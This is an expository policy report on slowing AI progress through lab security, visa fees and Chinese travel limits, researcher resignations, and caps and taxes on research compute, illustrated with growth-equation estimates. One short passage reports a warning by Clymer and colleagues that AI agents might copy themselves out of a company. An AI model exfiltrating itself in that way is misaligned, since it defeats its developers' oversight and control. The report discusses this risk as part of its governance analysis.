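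Classified projects do not provide a usable figure either. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided its work into strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists inside its isolated laboratory at Los Alamos. He evidently thought compartments would hinder the work too much there. Nobody knows how long the project would have taken under different rules.

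If level 4 measures reduced a developer's research input by a fifth, a figure chosen only for illustration, the growth equation with λ at 0.6 implies that its methods would at first improve about 13% more slowly. If its research input kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would make up the missing fifth in about three months, and its progress would stay about three months behind where it would have been. A follower that has a fixed stock of chips and depends on this developer's methods would then fall nine months behind its old schedule, six because it has to rediscover each method and three because the leader finds them later. The lasting delay would be longer if security became more burdensome as the company grew, for example because more staff needed more compartments.

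Automated AI research could reduce this burden. Copies of an AI system do not change jobs or discuss their work at conferences, and the company can decide which files each copy can access. Level 4 of the RAND framework rules out coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, but an AI developer can run its own model on those systems.

Automation also makes theft more dangerous, because stealing the weights of an AI that can do research could give a rival a way to find new methods as well as a finished model. Clymer and colleagues warn that a thief could use such AI to build more powerful systems without a talented human workforce, and that AI agents might copy themselves out of the company. They therefore want strong security in place before AI systems can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help.

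### What a safer lead does to the race

Bostrom's point about openness, that a company with a longer lead can choose to use the extra time to take more care, also applies to security. A company that expects a rival to steal its work has less reason to wait. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities gives developers time to establish safety practices before more competitors reach the frontier and agreement becomes harder.

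But a lead that nobody can steal is also worth more, so companies and governments may spend more to get it. Rivals who cannot see what the leader is doing may overestimate its progress and hurry. Secrecy can also make them more cautious. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled an AI race mathematically and found that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to neglect safety, while one that knows nothing has to balance the chance of winning against the chance of disaster. The model is very simple, and real companies learn a good deal about their competitors from the products those competitors release.

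*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a situation in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This requires security that keeps out terrorists and criminals but still lets rival states see each other's progress and interfere with it. Level 5 security might remove the threat of sabotage, and a rival that feared losing its chance to interfere could attack before the defences were finished.

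### Help from the state, and objections to it

Companies can reach the lower levels alone, and they have commercial reasons to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help. A state can certify secure buildings, pass on intelligence about planned attacks, and vet job applicants far more thoroughly than an employer can. The study advises companies that may need this protection to start planning now.

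Such security would also support other ways of slowing AI. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, and list the protection of algorithmic secrets among the questions it raises. If methods kept leaking during a halt, small groups with unmonitored chips could use them.

The same two researchers warn against the US government racing to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They expect such a project to keep AI away from terrorists better than private companies would, but they think it carries high risks of war, loss of control of AI and a lasting authoritarian order. State security for private companies need not lead to such a project, but it would give officials a say in who may work on frontier AI and who may see the results.

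The letter that Microsoft organised makes a related objection, arguing that having only a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure, and that outsiders find flaws in open models that a closed company might miss. Clymer and colleagues accept that the spread of AI can strengthen defences against misuse and prevent a concentration of power. They still favour caution once models can improve themselves to the point of causing a catastrophe, at least until society has shown that it can withstand an attack.

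Safety researchers outside the companies would lose access to these methods first. Many methods make models both more capable and safer, so a company would find it hard to share its safety methods while keeping its capability methods secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful and brought their behaviour closer to what people wanted. If its inventors had kept it in a level 5 compartment, academics could not have studied its weaknesses.

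Governments could also vet some outside researchers and admit them, but the United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. The RAND framework requires protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards.

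## Visa fees and travel bans on AI researchers

The United States has tried since September 2025 to charge employers $100,000 for many new skilled-worker visas, and China has required some of its AI specialists to ask permission before they travel abroad. The United States says it wants to protect American workers, and China wants to keep valuable technology in the country. Neither government adopted its measure to slow AI, but both measures could change how many people work on frontier AI and where they work.

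### Where leading AI researchers come from

The best-known figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute. It covers researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo counts all of these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field, and those the organisers chose to give talks as the top 2%. It uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for their country of birth.

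| Group | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Works in China | Works in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| Top 2% | 26% | 28% | 12% | 57% |

In the wider group, 38% of the researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many came as students and stayed. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues found in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) that more than 80% of foreigners who earned an AI doctorate at an American university were still in the country five years later. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still there in 2025.

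China depends less on American training than it used to. In 2019 only 11% of MacroPolo's wider group worked in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution reported in 2025 that, of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, more than half had never left China to study or work. American visa rules could not have slowed DeepSeek by keeping those people out.

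The conference figures are four years old, and they probably undercount the leading American companies, whose staff now publish less.

### The American visa fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists for a few years. On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with many new applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Suspends the Entry of Certain Alien Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) says the proclamation is meant to curb abuses that "displace U.S. workers and undermine national security".

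The fee has large exceptions. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) puts the usual cost at $2,000 to $5,000 and notes that the new fee does not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says an employer must pay if the authorities cannot approve the application as a change of status inside the country. WilmerHale's *New Proclamation Restricts Entry of H-1B Visa Holders and Imposes $100,000 Fee* (2025) explains that the government can also exempt individuals or whole companies. A company could therefore avoid the fee when hiring a Chinese student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, but would normally owe it for someone it recruited directly from Beijing.

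Twenty states sued over the $100,000 H-1B visa fee in December 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026, holding that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the proclamation for another year in September, but the government still could not collect the fee at that point. A second appeals court was considering the US Chamber of Commerce's challenge, which a different judge had rejected.

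The fee was in force in March 2026, when the government held its annual lottery for most new H-1B visas. News Times (2026) reports that registrations fell by 38.5% from the year before, which implies a total of about 212,000. Registrations were already falling before the fee, from 758,994 for the 2024 fiscal year to 470,342 for 2025 and 343,981 for 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Much of the earlier fall came from a rule that stopped employers from improving a worker's chances by registering the same person several times.

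The fee's effects are also hard to separate from those of a change in the lottery. Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) reports that the March draw was the first to favour senior and highly paid workers. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) attributes the shift in applications to both changes.

Employers still filled all 85,000 places under Congress's annual cap, according to SHRM, a human-resources association. The main change was in who got them. Immigration agency figures in News Times show that 71.5% of the selected workers had an American master's degree or higher, up from 57% a year earlier. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (Kulkarni, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which mostly supply routine computing services, had fallen by 92%. A frontier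 developer may have found it slightly easier to keep a foreign researcher who had studied in America, because fewer of these firms were in the lottery and high earners had better odds.

Universities and non-profit research institutes are outside the annual cap, so the lottery figures do not show how the fee affected them. The $100,000 fee is more than a year's salary for most junior researchers at a university. A company that pays its best researchers millions can afford the fee, and can often avoid it by using the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which also has no annual limit. The policy is therefore more likely to slow academic research, including work on safety, than research at the frontier.

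### China's travel limits

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian article, summarises Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed sources. It says that since early 2026 the Chinese government has restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also says that in September the government told some executives in AI and chip-making that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips.

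New exit rules also took effect on 15 September. The authorities can now stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* carries a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo that the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It was still unclear how officials would enforce the rules.

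Chinese officials worry about losing people and methods. According to the Bloomberg report, their concern grew after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. China's government later made Meta undo the deal.

These limits could slow American developers more than Chinese ones. If Chinese specialists cannot leave, Chinese companies keep people whom American companies might have hired. But Chinese researchers lose contact with people abroad, and some may emigrate before they become important enough for the state to stop them. Bloomberg expects the policy to make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. No published work has yet measured its effect on research.

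### Earlier losses of scientists

Past restrictions offer better evidence because economists have had time to compare affected people and institutions with unaffected ones. In 1921 and 1924 the United States introduced immigration quotas that sharply reduced arrivals from eastern and southern Europe. Petra Moser and Shmuel San, in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020), used biographical records and patents to trace more than 80,000 American scientists. They estimate that, because of the quotas, American science had 1,165 fewer scientists born in those regions.

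Moser and San then compared other research fields with those in which such immigrants had been active before the quotas. American patenting in the immigrants' fields fell by 68% relative to the rest, and the effect lasted into the 1960s. Fewer scientists worked in these fields, and each patented less, which suggests that the immigrants had helped their colleagues invent. The study counts American inventions, so it doesn't show how much of the missing work scientists did in other countries.

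From 1933, Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including about 18% of mathematics professors. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares departments that lost many people with those that lost none. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. When Allied bombing destroyed 10% of a department's buildings, output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Losing the most distinguished scientists was especially damaging.

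In other studies, Waldinger found that the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but doctoral students in the affected departments had worse careers. His comparison of people and buildings is a poor guide to the value of computing power, because German scientists in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI researchers do now.

Much of the work that Germany lost continued elsewhere. Leo Szilard, who later campaigned for secrecy about fission, left Germany in 1933. Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that American patenting rose by 31% in the refugees' areas of chemistry. The dismissals slowed German science, but it is much less clear that they slowed science as a whole.

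Companies that can't get visas for foreign workers can hire abroad instead. The annual limit on H-1B visas dropped from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and lotteries in 2007 and 2008 left it to chance which employers got the workers they wanted. Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023) found that multinational companies hired about 0.4 people at their foreign offices for each visa they failed to get. The most international companies hired about 0.9, so for them the restriction mostly changed where the work was done. This hiring was mainly in India, China and Canada. Reuters reports a similar response to the recent visa changes, with Google's parent company, Alphabet, moving to expand in India. Glennon's figures cover skilled workers in general, and an elite researcher may be harder to replace.

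Hostility can drive researchers away even if the law lets them stay. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions to counter Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to China and did not accuse them of spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

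Actual behaviour changed less than these answers might suggest. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others as US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese scientists who remained in America also became 2 to 6% less productive, so some output was lost rather than moved abroad. The study covers the general rise in tension, so only part of this is due to the prosecutions.

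Total output also falls if people do worse work where they move. In *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Ruchir Agarwal and colleagues (2023) followed medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers. Those who moved to the United States produced much more research than equally talented medallists elsewhere. The same probably holds in AI, since a researcher who moves from a company with many chips to one with few can test fewer ideas.

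George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found no evidence that the Soviet mathematicians who came to America after 1992 greatly increased the total output of mathematics. American mathematicians who worked on the same topics began to publish less. University posts and journal pages were scarce, so the newcomers partly took the place of others. Experiment compute is also scarce in AI companies, so an extra researcher there may partly displace someone else's experiments.

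### How much would fewer researchers slow AI?

The growth equation can illustrate the size of the effect, with numbers chosen only as an example. Suppose that labour (L) and experiment compute (C) each contribute half of research input:

R = L^0.5 · C^0.5

With λ at 0.6, the growth rate of methods varies as L^0.3, where L is the number of researchers. If a measure removes 20% of researchers and compute stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 0.8^0.3, or 0.935, so progress slows by about 6.5% at first, from threefold a year to 2.8-fold. The effect is small because the remaining researchers have more compute each and duplicate less of one another's work.

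Three adjustments make it smaller still:

| Assumption added at each step | Labour lost | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.5% |
| Foreign offices replace 0.4 of each lost researcher, as in Glennon's study | 12% | 3.8% |
| Higher pay attracts enough people to fill a quarter of the remaining gap | 9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems do half of all research labour | 4.5% | 1.4% |

The pay adjustment accounts for employers responding to a shortage of researchers by raising pay, which keeps some from leaving, and by recruiting physicists and software engineers who would otherwise work on something else. The last step assumes that AI can completely take over a researcher's tasks. If human judgement limits progress, people will matter more than their share of the work suggests, and the slowdown will be larger.

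The calculation also counts all researchers equally. Waldinger's results suggest that losing a few exceptional researchers could do more harm than losing many average ones, but governments exempt exceptional researchers and companies try hardest to keep them.

A restriction that kept slowing recruitment would have a larger effect. If it lowered the annual growth of research staff at leading AI companies from 2.4-fold to twofold, those companies would have 42% fewer researchers after three years than without the restriction. Methods would then be improving about 15% more slowly, before any of the adjustments in the table. But several governments would have to act together to achieve that worldwide. According to MacroPolo's figures, 42% of the top 20% of researchers worked in the United States in 2022, so a 20% cut there would remove only about 8% of the world's total.

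### Resignations and the call to leave

Researchers can also withdraw their own labour. In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He decided to explain his departure after another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had come to see the race as unavoidable and concluded they could only keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

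On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, asked staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work there does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release. Bengio wants people to help organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

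The common reply is that such an exodus would remove the most cautious people and leave the others in charge. Bengio himself accepts that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, imagines a rushed company that cares little about safety. He thinks that about ten concerned employees could still introduce precautions that need few resources, provided these did not inconvenience their colleagues much.

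Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, and 30 of those 50 leave. Even if the 30 had contributed as much to better methods as anyone else, losing 3% of its researchers would slow the company's algorithmic progress by only about 0.9%, while its safety team would shrink by 60%. Some of the safety work would continue at METR or LawZero, but without the same access to unreleased models.

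Resignations can do more if they change what a company decides. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. A threat from nearly the whole staff is evidently very powerful, but those employees wanted to keep their company going, while Bengio is asking a minority to resign to slow theirs.

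Cautious people who leave an AI company can also speed up the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and their company now builds some of the most capable models. Bengio's proposal avoids this only if the people who leave also stay away from new frontier companies.

### Fairness, rivals and the case for limits

Visa and travel rules restrict people because of their nationality, unlike resignation, which is a personal choice. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that everyone may leave any country, including their own. China's rules reportedly also restrict the spouses and children of some AI executives. An American ban on foreign researchers would also affect many who came to work on safety, and students who have spent years in the country.

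Driving researchers away can also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles. An AI researcher who leaves the leading country for a rival might bring knowledge of the leader's methods and save the rival months of work. The restriction would then speed up the rival considerably while slowing the frontier only a little.

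The strongest arguments for limiting researchers' movement concern narrower aims than slowing AI progress. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that this could exclude 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Supporters say the rule keeps military know-how from a rival, and defending it on those grounds does not require a judgement about how fast science should move. But the rule can also exclude people who would have stayed in America permanently.

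The philosopher Gillian Brock defends some limits on emigration in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), written with Michael Blake, who opposes them. She argues that poor countries may require doctors and other professionals they have trained to serve at home for a limited time, because others would lose essential services if these professionals left. Her argument applies less well to China's travel restrictions on AI researchers. China could say that it also paid to educate them, but it is not short of them in the way a poor country is short of doctors, and it has announced no date on which they can again travel freely.

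## Caps on computing power for experiments

A government could cap the computing power that researchers use for experiments, instead of reducing the number of researchers. The researchers could have as many ideas as before, but they could test fewer of them, or test them only on small models.

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that large clusters are hard to hide, governments can keep chips away from a user, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of this control. Their argument fits large training runs better than experiments, which consist of many smaller jobs that are harder to tell apart from the other work in a data centre.

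### Why research uses so much computing power

A researcher with a new idea usually trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes. Many ideas fail at this stage, for example because they correct a weakness that larger models don't have or make training unstable in larger models. Companies also do "derisking runs", large rehearsals that Epoch AI counts separately from the final training run. They use other research compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release.

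Together, this work costs far more than the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company and period | Spending on research and development (R&D) compute | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
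| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are estimates, while the two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Denain and Wu warn that shares of spending differ from shares of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers debug code or wait for the next job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

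Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's computing costs reached $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That total includes the cost of serving users, whose numbers have also grown, so the share spent on research may have changed.

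### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much computing power researchers had needed to develop the methods that companies use. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, that were used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models on which these were based. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second.

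The transformer shows how such an estimate works. Its inventors at Google used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. They trained their largest model for three and a half days, or 302,400 seconds, and assumed that each chip performed 9.5 trillion operations a second:

8 × (9.5 × 10^12) × 302,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

They also trained a smaller model and many variants with parts removed or changed. Barnett adds up the computation for all of these and gets 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The machine's peak speed was about 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth that of one H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used in 2025.

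FlashAttention, from 2022, changed how transformers use a chip's memory. A transformer compares each word in a passage with the others, and earlier software kept moving the resulting table of numbers in and out of the chip's slow main memory. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. The result is mathematically the same, so its inventors did not need long training runs to show that models would still learn well. They trained some models anyway, and Barnett estimates that they used a total of 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, on hardware about as fast as eight A100 chips.

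Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing an existing calculation. But several needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations different caps would have allowed. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the two caps block different innovations. For example, ZeRO fits under the first cap but not the second. By Barnett's figures, both caps together would have left only 12 to 14 of the 36.

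### How far the result holds

Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out most failures. Even if failed attempts multiplied the compute used for every innovation by ten, 15 of the 36 would still fit under the GPT-2 cap, assuming the nine that used negligible compute still did. Researchers may also have used more compute than they needed.

A more serious problem is that the study covers which innovations would have been possible under a cap, not how quickly researchers would have found them. Barnett suggests that a regulator could give each developer a budget of, say, 10^21 FLOP a month. FlashAttention's published experiments would use more than half of one month's budget, while those for multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method from 2024, would use 13 years' worth.

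The published experiments in Barnett's catalogue total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI had the computing capacity of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform that many operations in less than an hour. Companies evidently spend most of their research compute on work the catalogue leaves out, such as failures, large-scale tests and secret methods. A cap could therefore prevent much of this work without making any single innovation in the catalogue impossible, but how much progress depends on that work is unknown.

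The catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues found two changes most important. One, the transformer, fits easily under the GPT-2 cap. The other came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 work on how to balance model size and the amount of training text. That work took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50 times the cap. Researchers could hardly have found this balance without training models of many sizes, but smaller models might have been enough.

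Most of the innovations that would have fitted under the caps are old. None of the eight from 2024 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, and seven of them used more than 30 times the computing power it allows. Barnett has no hardware figures for the 2024 innovations, so his result for the cap of eight H100s is based entirely on earlier ones.

The catalogue also excludes methods that companies keep secret and post-training methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Barnett thinks post-training experiments may have used less compute than pretraining ones, but he expects this could change as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning. A later team often has to confirm that a method works in a large model, and he does not count the compute this takes.

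### Why a cap could work better later

The FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year, but performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If the FLOP needed for a typical experiment kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed a fixed cap of ten times today's level in about two and a half years.

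If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett projects that the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and, unless its FLOP are negligible, 10^24 operations. The time needed on different amounts of hardware shows how a cap would become tighter:

| Work | FLOP | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days | 26 minutes |
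| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1 year | 3 days |
| Projected median innovation, 2028 | 10^24 | 10 years | 1 month |

These times assume that each chip runs at 40% of its 1,000 TFLOP/s peak, and they ignore memory limits. A team with eight chips could still repeat the work of 2017 in an afternoon, but it could not keep up with the typical research of 2028.

Caps at the projected levels would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the computing power used to train frontier models in 2025, so they would be far stricter than any limit companies now face. The trend may also overstate how much computing power research requires, because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, some of which would probably work at a smaller size.

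### Export controls and DeepSeek

The closest real test began in October 2022, when the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

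Scarce computing power may have directed DeepSeek's research towards efficiency. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing a model's record of the text it has already processed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek later used to train R1, scores several answers to the same problem against their average, which avoids training a second model to judge them. DeepSeek also wrote software that exchanged data between chips while they calculated, to reduce delays from the H800's slow connections. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that a company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. A company planning an enormous training run loses more if an untested idea fails.

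The other reading is that scarcity slowed Chinese developers and DeepSeek did well despite it. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced many of the most notable innovations, including transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference through better methods, although distillation may narrow the gap several-fold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had enough money and that its problem was the chip bans.

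Barnett's figures suggest that the export controls left DeepSeek with enough chips to invent individual methods. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that he lists for its V3 model, and four of those five were among the more compute-intensive in his catalogue. The published experiments for multi-head latent attention would have taken little more than two days on 2,048 H800s. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, but nobody knows how many other ideas DeepSeek would have tested with ten times as many chips.

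Several other things make the case hard to interpret. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, smuggled some and rented others through foreign cloud services, so the controls were never a strict cap. American companies also want efficient models, because they pay to run them for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries did not change much before 2026, which would explain why Chinese models did not fall much further behind. It expects the controls to matter more over the next two or three years, as American companies open much larger data centres.

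If scarcity does redirect research, strict caps could lead researchers to concentrate on methods that take little compute to develop and work best in systems trained with little compute, as Barnett warns. These methods are the most useful to someone who wants to train a dangerous model below a legal threshold or on unmonitored chips. American companies can also apply DeepSeek's published methods with far more hardware.

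### Calero's cap, tax and backstop

In June 2026 Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposed limits on all the compute that a company uses for research. He is unsure whether slowing AI will ever be desirable, but wants a workable method to be ready. His plan has three parts:

- **A hard cap** on each company's total R&D compute in a year.
- **A progressive tax** on compute below the cap, starting high enough to spare small companies.
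- **A limit on any single training run**, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one enormous model.

The cap lets a regulator know how much research compute a company uses, but the regulator may set it so low that it ruins the industry or so high that it has no effect. A tax makes the cost more predictable and lets a company continue the research it values most, but its effect weakens as companies become richer and more willing to pay. The limit on the size of single training runs acts sooner, because a larger run makes a model more capable immediately, while slowing research takes several years to show an effect. It could also slow research into methods. Calero notes that reasoning training would not have worked on a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run.

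Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute a year, each costing $100 million. The first 40 units are untaxed, the next 30 are taxed at 20% and the last 30 at 60%. A company that uses 90 units spends $9 billion before tax, about what OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It pays $600 million in tax on the middle band and $1.2 billion on the top one. If it split into two companies using 45 units each, they would pay only $200 million in total, and their combined cap would be 200 units. The rules would therefore have to treat related companies as one.

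| Part | How a regulator would measure it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | FLOP in all research, including failed runs, checked against total compute minus inference | Relabel research as inference, split into several companies, or use research done elsewhere |
| Progressive tax | The same count | The same methods, or simply pay |
| Limit on single runs | FLOP in one training run | Divide a run into stages and report each as a separate run |

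Inference means running a finished model, usually to answer users. Calero's check subtracts inference from the total, which requires a clear boundary between inference and research, but the two already overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for a customer. Models also run this way when they write synthetic data, or when AI agents write code for the company's own researchers. Calero would count any compute that the company controls or buys from other AI providers if the results help its research. Applying this rule would require access to internal records, because chip activity alone would not show who benefits from an answer.

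Even a developer's total compute is uncertain. Cloud companies run some OpenAI and Anthropic models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the two developers' totals change by 10 to 25% depending on whether this compute is counted. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and other products, so a regulator would have to decide which of that work counts as AI research. An error of 10 to 25% would matter less for a cap that halved a company's research compute than for one meant to cut it by 10%.

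A lasting cap could slow progress a lot. If labour and compute each contribute half of research input and λ is 0.6, as assumed earlier, the growth rate of methods varies as C^0.3. This example assumes that a company's experiment compute would otherwise triple every year, about as fast as Epoch AI expects OpenAI's total compute budget to grow in 2026. A cap that froze it for two years would leave the company with a ninth of the experiment compute it would have had, and its methods would improve about 48% more slowly. If labour cannot replace compute at all, the growth rate varies as C^0.6 and the slowdown is about 73%. If abundant AI labour can replace most experiments, the slowdown could be close to zero.

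Calero would rather let the cap rise slowly than stop research for a few months. Chips keep improving during a short pause, so companies can make up much of the lost ground when it ends. A long slowdown has a related problem, which he calls an overhang. Over time, cheaper chips and outside research let more people reach the forbidden capabilities and increase what a company gains by breaking the rules. To reduce this pressure, a regulator would have to raise the cap over time or also restrict research elsewhere.

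The cap would mainly slow the leading companies, since smaller ones would stay below it. Calero accepts that followers would get closer to the frontier, which can increase some risks, and that published research would continue to help everyone. The largest developers' research would also use only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, and part of that served users. A cap on the whole field would cover more chips, but it would also apply to universities and start-ups.

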